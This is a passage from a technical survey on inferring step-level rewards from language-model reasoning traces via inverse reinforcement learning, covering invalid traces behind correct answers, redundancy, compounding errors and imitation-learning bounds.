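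The rate of flawed reasoning is much lower under a looser standard. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) gave very low reasoning scores to 66 of 996 traces with correct answers (6.6%). Guo and colleagues counted any flaw, so both figures can be right.

The same pattern appears outside mathematics. *RealCompanion* (2026) is a collection of questions about long real-world conversations, each with a reference reply and a written reason for it. An independent audit, partly by hand, estimated that close to a fifth of the reasons were wrong but disputed only 7 of the 1,533 replies.

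One explanation is that an outcome reward pays nothing for good steps. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured what training on such a reward does to traces. Their first measure, the *causal importance* of the reasoning, captures whether the model uses its trace. They cut the trace off after k of its T tokens and make the model answer at once. If p_k is the probability that it then gives to its eventual answer, the measure is

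$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \text{JS}(p_k, p_T),$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are (here, each is a yes-or-no distribution with the given probability). CIR is zero if the model is as sure of its answer at the beginning of the trace as at the end. The second measure, *sufficiency*, captures whether a reader could follow the trace. They delete the answer from it and give the rest to another model, once with the question and once without. The trace is sufficient if both attempts produce the same answer.

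Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle. The causal importance of its reasoning trace fell on 19 of them, and the trace's sufficiency fell on 17. On the puzzles where both ended up low, training the model to answer without a trace worked about as well. Both measures rose reliably on puzzles where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points, presumably because the model couldn't solve those without a trace.

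A step can be valid without influencing the answer, so low causal importance isn't an error in itself. But it is a problem for IRL, which treats each step as a choice made in pursuit of the reward. If the model's answer was already fixed before the first step, IRL would be inferring a reward from choices that didn't affect the outcome.

### A benchmark where a program checks every step

Models trained only on valid steps also produce invalid ones, so training on outcomes can't be the whole explanation. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) showed this with iGSM, a synthetic relative of GSM8K. A program generates each problem, so the quantities a correct solution needs, and how they depend on each other, are known exactly.

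In one of their examples, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut), each salt marsh has 3 more manatees than a manatee has ilea, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so only the remainder after dividing by 23 counts. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 glands and 18 ilea. Each manatee therefore has 39 organs, which reduces to 16, and the marsh has 21 × 16 = 336 organs, which reduces to 14. The problem also mentions walruses, which are irrelevant.

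A trace defines one quantity per sentence, and a checker tests four things:

- every name in a step has an earlier definition
- each step uses exactly the quantities that the problem prescribes
- the arithmetic is right
- the last step defines the quantity in the question

Suppose a trace adds the number of manatees, instead of the number of glands, to the number of ilea. There are 21 manatees and 21 glands, so the answer is still right, but the step is invalid because the number of organs per manatee doesn't depend on the number of manatees.

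Puduppully and colleagues trained 124-million-parameter models from scratch on problems that need up to 15 operations, each paired with a valid trace that has no unnecessary steps. They then tested the models on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths.

| Operations | Correct answer | Correct answer and valid trace | Invalid traces among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 98.3% | 0.5% |
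| 20 | 83.3% | 77.0% | 7.5% |
| 23 | 58.0% | 39.7% | 31.6% |

Within the training range, the model is near-optimal under both rewards, with gaps of 0.012 and 0.017. This further supports the optimistic view of easy problems. At 23 operations, the gaps are 0.42 and 0.60, as we would expect if errors accumulate with length. At that length, a correct answer is also no longer good evidence of a valid trace. Training for twice as long barely changed these results.

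At 23 operations, 750 correct answers have invalid traces. Just over half of these traces (384) pass every check that doesn't require the problem itself, and they account for 16% of all the correct answers. They parse, define their terms and get the arithmetic right, but nearly all of them use a wrong quantity somewhere. A reader who skimmed one would probably accept it. Most of the other invalid traces don't parse, so they would be easy to filter out.

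Some of these errors leave the final answer correct only because of the unusual arithmetic. In 119 traces, the model computed a wrong value and later multiplied it by zero, which is common when every number is between 0 and 22. In ordinary arithmetic, more of these mistakes would spoil the answer, so the exact figure of 31.6% shouldn't be applied to other problems or to larger models. The trend with length is more likely to hold elsewhere, and Guo and colleagues' human graders found an even higher rate in much larger models on much harder problems.

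### Why good answers don't vouch for the steps

Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on damaged traces. "Swapped" traces are well-formed solutions to a different problem. For "shuffled" traces, they scrambled the words and numbers in the first 10% or 30% of the sentences (rounded up). The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
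|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| 10% shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| No trace | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace, yet it answered about 82% of the problems within the training range correctly. The model with no trace did better, so models of this size can evidently solve short problems without a trace, and the irrelevant traces only lowered accuracy. On long problems, the swapped model did little better than always answering 0, which is correct about 15% of the time.

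With light shuffling, the model learned to begin each solution with a block of gibberish, so none of its traces could pass the checker, yet its accuracy matched that of the model trained on valid traces at every length. The 2-point difference at 23 operations is noise, since two runs on valid traces differed by 10 points. Most of each trace was still intact, and with 30% shuffled the model still did far better at 15 operations than with no trace. Traces therefore help with long problems, and can do so even when they are invalid.

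For IRL, this means successful imitation doesn't show that a method has recovered the right reward for steps. If one of the standard methods were run on the shuffled traces, the inferred reward would favour starting with gibberish, because every demonstration does. A model trained on that reward would write gibberish, then solve the problem, and score as well as a model whose reward favoured valid steps. This is an inference from the results of Puduppully and colleagues, who trained their models by direct imitation and didn't infer any rewards. The same limitation applies to any paper whose only evidence for its step scores is that answers improved. Harder test problems would expose a reward learned from swapped traces, but not one learned from lightly shuffled traces, so finding out whether the step scores are right requires checking the steps themselves.

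Another of their experiments shows that training problems can fail to distinguish between two objectives. The creators of iGSM had noticed that their models compute only the quantities a question needs, and took this as a sign of planning. But every training problem asks about the last quantity in a chain, so "compute what the question needs" and "compute everything that leads to the end of the chain" produce identical traces. Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of each problem but asked about a different quantity. In problems with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unnecessary steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%, or from 1.3% to 9.6% when the problems had more irrelevant facts. Nearly all the extra steps led toward the end of the original chain.

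Most traces stayed minimal, so the model had mostly learned to follow the question. The exceptions reflect the same kind of ambiguity as the two guesses about Beth's author. Whether traces were minimal also depended heavily on the demonstrations. After training on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, only 40% of the model's traces at 15 operations were minimal, compared with 99.9% before.

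### Detours, repetition and abandoned attempts

Long traces by reasoning models contain much more than the steps that a solution needs. Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, cut correct traces short at different points and made the model answer immediately. If a trace has N steps and k is the shortest beginning from which the model gets the right answer, its *redundancy* is

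$$\rho = 1 - \frac{k}{N}.$$

Four models with 7 to 671 billion parameters had average redundancy between 61% and 93% on GSM8K and the harder MATH-500. On the hardest MATH-500 problems, it was still between 46% and 85%. For two of the models, the first step alone was enough in more than half of the correct traces.

These figures are probably on the high side, because k is the first point where the model gets the answer right, and it may do so by luck and then switch to another answer. The models may also have seen such well-known problems before. Other definitions give lower figures. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) counts the tokens after a model first reaches its eventual answer, right or wrong, and finds 41–52% across five models. *APR* (2026) counts what comes after the answer has stopped changing, and finds 39.8% for correct traces and 42.5% for incorrect ones, so continuing past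 the answer doesn't seem to depend on whether it is right.

Under an outcome reward, this is not wasteful. A model that checks its answer five times could be doing exactly what its training reward favours. Zhai and colleagues prove that if the reward ignores length, no finite average stopping time is optimal. Roughly, another step might help and is never penalised, so the model never has a reason to stop. This requires a discount factor of 1, since a lower one would reduce the reward for later answers.

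If the reward penalizes length, whether a demonstration is near-optimal depends on whether its checking raises accuracy enough to offset the penalty for the extra tokens. *First Try Matters* (2025) compares the first answer in each trace with the last. Everything after the first answer took up 16.8–47.8% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4–3.5 percentage points. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a full-length trace carries a penalty of c, a model that spends 30% of its tokens on checks and gains 2.5 points should keep them when 0.3c is less than 0.025, or c is below about 0.08. The checks are therefore worthwhile at a penalty of 0.05 but not at 0.2.

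Most checks also change nothing. *First Try Matters* classifies the majority as confirming an answer the model already had, and *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) describes most reflection after the answer as shallow. In that study, models prompted to reflect more thoroughly fixed 69% of the errors they had previously failed to correct. This suggests that models usually check less well than they could, which would be non-optimal under the outcome reward too.

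Abandoned attempts and contradictions are more clearly a sign of trouble. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analysed 960 traces by a 4-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). Longer traces were less accurate, and among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more repeated calculations and self-contradictions. Hard problems could cause both these flaws and the wrong answers, so we can't conclude that the flaws made the answers wrong. Abandoning a failed method can also be the right decision.

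IRL tends to treat all of this as intended. If a demonstrator nearly always rechecks a finished answer, a maximum-entropy method infers that rechecking is valuable. A length penalty like Wu and colleagues' would have to undo the influence of this long-winded demonstrator, and the measurements suggest that most reasoning models are long-winded in this way.

### Solutions that leave out the search

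Published solutions, by contrast, are correct and short, and usually valid apart from steps the reader can fill in, so they do well under all three rewards. The problem is that they don't show what the writer knew.

*Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation* (Mendes, Park and Ritter, 2026) describes how expert solutions skip steps that a human reader can supply and leave out the backtracking that led to them. Fine-tuning a reasoning model directly on such solutions makes it worse at reasoning. Du and colleagues asked former competitors to solve 50 problems and write down their thinking in detail. A 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on these solutions solved only 5.5% of the test problems, compared with 19.3% when it was fine-tuned on a reasoning model's traces.

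Du and colleagues point out that people usually write a solution after they have found it, and put conclusions before the steps that led to them. But when the volunteers rearranged their solutions into the order of discovery, the score was 4.5%. The rearranged solutions may still have lacked the real search, or there may have been another problem. Du and colleagues suspect that the volunteers' differing styles also made the solutions hard to learn from. Polished solutions clearly seem to be poor material for imitation, but it is much less certain that the missing search is the main reason.

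Models can produce polished solutions as well. Developers sometimes give a model the answer and ask for a derivation, which takes less compute than having the model find the answer itself. *CoTranslator* (Tang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that these derivations often use the answer to skip necessary reasoning. A 4-billion-parameter student model trained on them averaged 21.7% on six mathematics benchmarks, even though the teacher model that wrote them was told to hide that it knew the answer. The student averaged 27.2% when trained on derivations the teacher had produced without being given the answer.

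In both cases the writer could see something missing from the record, such as a page of failed attempts or the answer itself. The token-level decision process defines the state as the text so far, which leaves out this information.

*Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Benac, Hüyük et al., 2026) studies this problem in medicine. Suppose treatment A is best for the 25% of patients with low blood pressure, and treatment B is best for everyone else. Doctors always choose correctly, but the records don't include blood pressure, so the patients look identical in the data. Because 75% of them get B, standard IRL infers that B is better and that the doctors are wrong a quarter of the time. Even though the doctors made no mistakes, a machine that maximised the inferred reward would give B to everyone, including the patients who need A.

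Benac and colleagues' method estimates how much information would have to be missing for the demonstrators to be near-optimal. It first fits an ordinary reward r̄ to the recorded observations x, then gives each patient n a set of adjustments z:

$$r_n(x,a) = \bar{r}(x,a) + \sum_k \kappa(x,\mu_k)\, z_{n,k,a}.$$

The function κ is largest when x is close to a reference point μ_k, so each adjustment affects only similar situations. The method searches for small adjustments that make the recorded actions fit, and their total size measures how much information may be missing. In a simulated navigation task where one hidden fact determined which of two routes to take, the adjustments raised prediction accuracy at the fork from 68% to almost 100%, with an average size of 1.2. With two independent hidden facts, the size was 2.7. On real intensive-care records, the size was 13.7 when the method was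 given only the time, and 5.6 when it was given every recorded measurement.

These results show that the measure responds to missing information when we know what is missing. They can't show whether the doctors in the real records were right, because the method assumes they were. With large enough adjustments, the method could explain any behaviour, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann raised.

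Extending the argument from medicine to reasoning is an inference, since Benac and colleagues tested only navigation and clinical tasks. The solver in our earlier example picks methods A, B and C 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time. So far we have treated the 20 departures from A in every 100 choices as either mistakes or a taste for variety. But the solver may first try a small case on scratch paper and use the result to choose the method that will work. Then all 100 choices could be right, and a model trained always to use A would fail on a fifth of the problems. The written solutions would look the same in either case. Benac and colleagues expect their method to struggle when observations have many dimensions, as text does, so it would be hard to apply here.

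Skipped steps are a slightly different problem, because the record also lacks some of the actions. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Missing Data* (Mai, Low and colleagues, 2019) addresses such gaps in driving records, where a car's GPS signal comes and goes. Its method computes the probability of an incomplete trip directly by solving systems of linear equations. This is practical on a road network, but with text, accounting for every passage a writer might have left out would lead to the same combinatorial explosion as computing the partition function.

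## Why does the number of steps matter?

Puduppully and colleagues trained models that were near-optimal on problems with 15 operations but far from optimal on problems with 23. The models had never trained on the longer problems, which explains part of the drop. But a solver whose skill never changed would also fail more often on longer problems, and long solutions are harder to interpret even when the solver is good.

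### Small errors add up

Suppose a solver has a 1% chance of a fatal error at each step, independently of the other steps. The chance of finishing T steps without one is 0.99^T, which is 60.5% for 50 steps and 13.4% for 200. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the solver's expected reward falls short of a perfect solver's by 0.395 for 50 steps and 0.866 for 200, even though it is within 0.01 of perfect at any single step. To stay within ε = 0.05 over 200 steps, the solver could make a fatal error at most about once in 3,900 steps.

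Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this calculation round. If p is the accuracy per step, the success rate falls to s after about

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

steps. With p = 0.99, half of all attempts have failed by step 69. With p = 0.999, this takes 693 steps.

How much this harms IRL depends on the method. Methods that assume an optimal demonstrator exclude the true reward, because the solver earns much less than the best achievable total. The Boltzmann model is less affected. Skalse and Abate's condition applies to each state separately, and it holds before the first error, where the right step is by far the most frequent. It fails after a fatal error, because no continuation can earn anything and all of them are equally good, but the solver hasn't noticed the error and continues doing careful arithmetic. On average, 114 of the 200 steps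 come at or after the first error. To explain the care in those steps, the method has to infer that sound steps are valuable in themselves, which might be useful to learn but isn't part of the true reward in this example.

The formula assumes that every step has the same accuracy, that errors are independent, and that the solver never corrects anything. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the uniform error rate, arguing that only a few "key" tokens carry much risk. If 20 of the 200 steps have a 1% chance of a fatal error and the others have none, the success rate is 81.8%, compared with 13.4% if all 200 carry that risk. The paper predicts that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the length of the text, so success would decline more gradually than the formula implies.

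Errors can also make later errors more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that assigned a number to each word, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50% chance of a flawless run by turn 15. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have been 86%. Sinha and colleagues then edited the record of earlier turns to vary the number of errors. Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start even with an error-free record, and it fell further as they inserted more errors. Models that reason at length before answering weren't affected by earlier mistakes. For other models, assuming that errors are independent is too optimistic.

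### When the solver can correct mistakes

Suppose the solver still makes an error at 1% of steps, but while an error is standing there is a 10% chance at each step that the solver notices and repairs it. The chance that the text is sound at the end settles at

$$\frac{0.10}{0.10 + 0.01} \approx 0.91,$$

and it is about the same for 50 steps as for 200. The remaining failures are mostly recent errors that the solver hasn't caught yet. The demonstrator is still not near-optimal for ε = 0.05, but length is no longer the reason.

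*How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?* (2026) finds a similar division in a simplified mathematical model of a language model. Suppose each step adds an error b and multiplies the existing error by r. After t steps the error is

$$z_t = b\,\frac{r^t - 1}{r - 1}.$$

With b = 1 and 50 steps, this comes to about 10 for r = 0.9 and 1,164 for r = 1.1. As r approaches 1, it approaches 50. The error levels off if each step shrinks the error carried into it, and grows exponentially if each step magnifies it. In the paper, the outcome depends on the balance between how much reasoning the model was trained on and how long its context is.

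It also matters which error the solver repairs. *FoE* (2026) describes the errors in a trace as trees, in which a wrong value leads to more wrong values wherever the solver reuses it. Correcting one of the later values usually doesn't stop new errors from appearing, because the original is still in the text, so correcting the original is much more effective. In Beth's problem, someone who notices that 86 doesn't divide evenly by 16 and rounds the answer has changed a later value and left the original error in place.

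### Credit for a repaired mistake

A good solver who makes and repairs errors will produce solutions like this one for Beth's problem: four batches make 8 dozen; 8 dozen make 86 cookies; no, 8 × 12 is 96; each person eats 6. An outcome reward gives this solution full marks because the answer is right. A method that treats every demonstrated line as good and gives each one a reward of 1 scores this solution 4 and the original three-line solution 3. A model trained on this reward would score highest by repeatedly making mistakes and repairing them, much as the vacuum robot dumps dirt so that it can clean it up.

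The optimality model is wrong in a similar way, because it treats all actions the demonstrator sometimes takes as equally good. If the demonstrator writes "86" in 30 of 100 solutions and "96" in the other 70, the inferred reward must give both the same value, including the rewards from later steps.

In one sense this is correct. Writing "86" doesn't lower the reward if the demonstrator always repairs the error and the true reward is an undiscounted outcome reward. It does lower the reward if the true reward penalises length or requires every step to be valid. It also lowers the expected reward of a learner who is worse at repairs. A model that copies the 30% error rate but repairs only half of its errors will get 85% of the answers right, compared with 100% for the demonstrator.

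The Boltzmann model does better here, rating "96" higher. But as with the dropped minus sign, it would rate the mistake higher if it were more common, even if the demonstrator always repaired it. The repair is good evidence that the demonstrator didn't intend the earlier line, but none of these methods treats it that way. They infer the value of "86" from how often the demonstrator writes it at that point.

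Deleting the error from the demonstration would solve the credit problem, but the repair would have to be deleted too, because it makes sense only after an error. A learner that will make its own errors might need to see the repair more than any other line in the solution.

### Ten ways to say the same thing

When a demonstrator split the correct step among three wordings, a false step written 40% of the time scored higher than each of them. With ten wordings, this can happen even when the demonstrator is right 90% of the time. If each correct token has a probability of 9% and one wrong token has 10%, token-level Boltzmann inference with β = 1 gives the wrong token a reward ln(10/9) ≈ 0.11 higher than each correct one, so a model that maximises this reward will always choose the wrong token.

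The more correct wordings there are, the more accurate the demonstrator has to be. With n equally common correct wordings and one wrong token, each correct wording is more likely than the wrong token only if the demonstrator is right more than n/(n + 1) of the time. This is 90.9% for ten wordings and 99.0% for a hundred. A long solution contains many such choices, and a single wrong one can make the answer wrong.

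Treating all ten wordings as one action would fix this, but someone would have to decide which texts mean the same thing. A cheaper remedy is to compare the demonstrator's probabilities with those of a *reference model*, which has similar habits of phrasing but is less good at the task. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, use the reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

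where π_SFT is a model fine-tuned on the demonstrations, and π_ref is the same model halfway through that training.

Suppose the fine-tuned model matches the demonstrator exactly, and the reference model is right half the time, giving each correct wording 5% and the wrong token 50%. Each correct wording gets a reward of ln(9/5) ≈ 0.59, and the wrong token gets ln(10/50) ≈ −1.61. The number of correct wordings no longer matters, because it lowers the probability of each one by the same factor in both models.

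The remedy is partial because it rewards any token that is more likely under the other model than under the reference model. If both models make the same error equally often, every token gets a reward of zero. If the reference model makes the error only 5% of the time and gives each correct wording a probability of 9.5%, the wrong token gets a reward of 0.69 and each correct one gets −0.05. This could easily happen when the demonstrators have a bad habit that the reference model hasn't fully picked up.

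Li and colleagues introduced the reference model mainly to correct for length. Log-probabilities are never positive, so adding them up favours short texts. A correct wording with a probability of 9% scores −2.41, so 10 such steps score −24 and 50 score −120. Subtracting the reference model's score removes this penalty, but it can also favour longer texts. In the example where the reference model is right half the time, each correct step scores 0.59, so the longer solution scores higher.

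Li and colleagues illustrated their reward with a problem about overtime pay, using an 8-billion-parameter model. They took a correct solution and changed a multiplication by 1.2 to one by 2.2. The reward for the altered digit was low, while the rewards for most other tokens barely changed. In this example, the token-level reward located an error without step labels. But the researchers inserted the error themselves, so the demonstrators probably didn't make it often. An error that is common in the demonstrations would be much harder to detect this way.

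### Most states appear only once

The phrasing example also assumes that we know the demonstrator's probabilities. We can estimate them at a road junction by counting how many drivers turn left, but worked solutions rarely share a state, so counting usually won't work for them.

Suppose we have 1,000 solutions to the same problem, all taking the same steps, and each step has ten equally common wordings. After three steps, each solution shares its exact text with about one other on average. After five steps the average is 0.01, so nearly every state occurs in just one solution. Assuming 1,000 solutions per problem is also generous, since a collection like GSM8K has only one.

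We learn almost nothing about a state from a single observation. If the reward can take any value in each state, the Boltzmann likelihood keeps rising as the reward for the one observed token grows, so the best fit makes that token infinitely better than the alternatives. We need a prior or penalty to prevent this. The reward also has to assign sensible values to texts that no demonstrator wrote, because almost every text a learner produces will be new.

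In practice, a neural network fills the gaps by giving similar scores to texts it represents similarly. This can work well. A network that has learned arithmetic might treat "8 dozen make 96 cookies" and "12 × 8 = 96" as the same step, which would also help with the phrasing problem. But it might also learn that solutions containing "let me check" tend to come from careful demonstrators, and reward the phrase. The demonstrations may fit both rules equally well, so which one the network learns depends largely on its earlier training. More demonstrations help only if they include cases that the two rules score differently.

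### Imitators get lost

Long solutions also cause problems for the learner, even if the demonstrator is excellent. A model that imitates complete solutions learns what to do in states the demonstrator reaches. After a mistake, it may be in a state that no demonstration covers, where it is more likely to make another.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps. Let η be the probability that the learner's action differs from the demonstrator's, averaged over states the demonstrator visits, and let each step cost between 0 and 1. Then

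$$\text{cost of learner} \le \text{cost of demonstrator} + T^2 \eta.$$

The demonstrator doesn't have to be optimal, since the bound only limits how much worse the learner does than the demonstrator. With η = 0.01, the learner could lose up to 25 points over 50 steps. Over 200 steps the bound is 400 points, which guarantees nothing because the most anyone can lose is 200.

The square arises because a longer task gives the learner more chances to make a first mistake and leaves more steps after it. If every step from the first mistake onward counts as one error, the learner makes an average of 10.9 errors over 50 steps and 114 over 200, about ten times as many errors in four times as many steps.

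The extra cost grows much more slowly with the number of steps if mistakes are recoverable. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) prove that the extra cost over T steps is at most uTη. Here η is the error rate in states that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over afterward. With u = 3 and η = 0.01, the bound is 1.5 points over 50 steps and 6 over 200. To make η small, their DAgger algorithm lets the learner act, asks the demonstrator what they would have done in each state it reached, and retrains on all the answers so far. For Beth's problem, this means showing the demonstrator a solution that already contains "86 cookies" and asking for the next line.

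*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) shows that in the worst case, algorithms that can question the demonstrator do no better than plain imitation. Questioning helps only if the learner can recover from mistakes, which is often possible in written reasoning because an author can correct a line at any time. Another way to teach recovery is to damage the learner's work on purpose. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) describes a model whose training randomly corrupts some of the values it has computed, so it has to learn to detect and fix the errors.

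Later work showed that the square isn't inevitable for plain imitation either. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, study learners trained by maximising the log-probability of the demonstrations, as in supervised fine-tuning. For a demonstrator who always acts the same way in the same state, the shortfall is at most about

$$\frac{R \log |\Pi|}{n},$$

where n is the number of demonstrations, |Π| is the number of policies the learner could represent, and R is the largest possible total reward. T doesn't appear. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, R is 1 however long the solution is. The main conditions are that the learner can represent the demonstrator's policy exactly and uses the same parameters at every step. For demonstrators who act randomly, the result is more complicated, and growth with the square of T can be unavoidable when every step carries its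 own reward.

This is encouraging for supervised fine-tuning on long traces, but it only guarantees that the learner will match the demonstrator. If the demonstrator gets 13.4% of 200-step problems right, so will the learner.

### Learners that can't copy the demonstrator

The condition that the learner can represent the demonstrator often fails. A small model may not be able to reproduce the reasoning of a much larger one, however many traces it sees. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) prove in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that length matters again in this case. Even if some policy available to the learner is within a small squared distance ε² of the demonstrator's distribution over texts of T tokens, next-token training can choose one whose squared distance is of order Tε², up to a maximum. If the best available policy has a squared distance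 of 0.001, training on 200-token texts could produce one with a squared distance of roughly 0.2, ignoring constant factors. The demonstrations contain enough information to avoid this, but no training objective that adds up a separate loss for each token can do so in general.

IRL can get around the problem because the learner practises by making its own attempts, which are scored. It can then find out which of its unavoidable mistakes lower the score a lot. Searching through all possible texts would take far too long, so efficient versions start the learner partway through the demonstrator's solutions. This is easy with text, since any unfinished solution can serve as a prompt.

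Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification*, ask when this still works for a learner that can't copy the demonstrator. With no further assumptions, it may not. They cite a family of problems with two actions per step and about 2^T states, in which the number of queries needed to get close to the optimum can grow like 2^T. This is true even if the algorithm can ask for the demonstrator's action values. Their positive result bounds the learner's average shortfall by

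$$T\kappa + T^2\xi + T\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{R}|}{n}}.$$

Here ξ is the error left over from the learner's practice, n is the number of rounds of training, and |𝓡| is the number of candidate rewards. More computation reduces both ξ and the square-root term. The remaining quantity, κ, measures the learner's limitations. It is based on the difference between the largest improvement that any actions could make to the learner's current policy, averaged over the demonstrator's states, and the largest improvement the learner can make. κ is the worst value of this difference over all candidate rewards and policies.

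κ can be small even if the learner doesn't match the demonstrator's actions, as long as it has some comparably good way to improve. If κ stays bounded as solutions get longer, the loss from the learner's limitations grows in proportion to T instead of T². But κ can be as large as T, and then the loss grows in proportion to T². The bound also assumes unlimited demonstrations, a reward between 0 and 1 at each step, and a set of candidate rewards that includes the true one. Nobody has measured κ for a small language model learning from a large one, so it is hard to say how much the theorem helps in practice.

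The demonstrator's states may also be the wrong places to practise, because the learner might never reach them on its own or might be unable to continue from them. A small model placed at line 40 of an elegant proof could have both problems. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues therefore suggest adding states from policies that the learner could follow, even if those policies are worse than the demonstrator's.

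Espinosa-Dice and colleagues tested this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, where a barrier blocked the route that the demonstrator had taken. Among the methods that let the learner practise, only the one that started it in states from the best policy still available to it solved the maze. Starting it in the demonstrator's states didn't work. The test favoured the successful method, because the researchers supplied data from that best policy, which a real developer wouldn't know in advance. It still shows a way to use weaker demonstrations without having to interpret them, because they determine only where the learner practises, and the reward still comes from the stronger demonstrator.

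### Looking less far ahead

A method for long solutions also has to choose how far ahead to look when it infers the reward. The natural choice is the demonstrator's own discount factor, if known. *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu, 2025) argues that a smaller one can give better results when there are few demonstrations.

With a small discount, only rewards in the next few steps matter, so relatively few policies can be optimal and there is less room to fit accidents of the data. With a discount near 1, almost any policy can be optimal for some reward. Let γ₀ be the true discount, γ̂ the one used for inference, and N the number of state-action pairs in the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the learned policy falls short of the demonstrator by at most

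$$\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\hat\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2N}\log\frac{|S|\,|\Pi_{\hat\gamma}|}{2\delta}} \;+\; \frac{\gamma_0-\hat\gamma}{(1-\gamma_0)(1-\hat\gamma)}R_{\max}.$$

R_max is the largest reward for one step, |S| is the number of states, and |Π_γ̂| is the number of policies that could be optimal at the discount γ̂. The part with the square root is the error from limited data, which grows with γ̂ and shrinks as N increases. The other part is the error from shortsighted planning, which falls to zero as γ̂ approaches γ₀. An intermediate value of γ̂ may therefore be best.

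The bound is too loose to show which γ̂ gives the smallest error. With γ₀ = 0.99 and R_max = 1, no policy can fall short of the optimum by more than 100, but the bound's term for shortsightedness is already 90 at γ̂ = 0.9. An upper bound with a minimum at an intermediate γ̂ doesn't prove that the actual error has one too, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

Xu and colleagues tested two IRL algorithms on four kinds of grid world with a true discount of 0.99. They counted the states in which the learned policy and the demonstrator chose different actions. With limited data, this count typically fell as the discount increased, then rose sharply. The best discount was below 0.99 for every task and every amount of data. They could choose a discount without knowing the true reward by fitting on 80% of the demonstrated actions and checking predictions on the rest. Policies chosen this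 way were nearly as good as the best and better than those learned with the true discount.

This is consistent with Skalse and Abate's theorem about wrong discounts, because Xu and colleagues use the same shorter-horizon discount to infer the reward and to train the policy. The shorter horizon gives a better combination of reward and discount, but the reward may be a bad guide when used with a different discount.

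The result may not carry over to reasoning. The theorem assumes a deterministic demonstrator who is exactly optimal, so it doesn't cover solvers who make mistakes. In the grid worlds, the algorithms could spread information from observed states to unobserved ones because every state could be reached from every other, which is not true of text. Shortsightedness may also do more harm in a proof than on a grid. At a discount factor of 0.9, a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.00003, compared with 0.37 at 0.99. A lemma that helps only at the end would therefore have almost no value unless the inferred reward credited the lemma itself.

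## How do methods for language-model reasoning use the assumption?

A method that learns a token-level reward from whole traces must distinguish good tokens from bad ones without step labels. Three recent methods do this differently. Li and colleagues use how often the demonstrator writes each token. In *Learning a Dense Reasoning Reward Model from Expert Demonstration* and a later revision, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a classifier and end up comparing final answers with the demonstrator's. Wu and colleagues check the answers with a verifier. All three groups trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters.

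### Fine-tuning is already inverse reinforcement learning

Sun and van der Schaar (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Demonstrations for LLM Alignment*, showed that supervised fine-tuning and adversarial training both try to match the demonstrator's distribution over complete texts. They differ in how they measure the mismatch. Both use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_y p(y) \log \frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

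but fine-tuning minimises KL(demonstrator ‖ learner) and adversarial training minimises KL(learner ‖ demonstrator).

The order matters when the learner can't match the demonstrator exactly. If the solver picks methods A, B and C 80, 15 and 5 percent of the time and the learner always picks A, the fine-tuning mismatch is infinite, because the learner never uses B or C. The adversarial mismatch is only ln(1/0.8) = 0.22. So fine-tuning spreads a limited learner over everything the demonstrator does, while adversarial training lets it produce only the most common behaviour. This is an advantage only if the most common behaviour is the best. If demonstrators drop a minus sign 70% of the time, adversarial training favours always dropping it (a mismatch of 0.36) over always keeping it (1.20).

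The demonstrations are the target under both measures. Sun and van der Schaar prefer them to human preference labels because demonstration data "always enjoys higher quality and less noise". That isn't true of all worked solutions, though it may be true of the helpful and harmless replies they studied.

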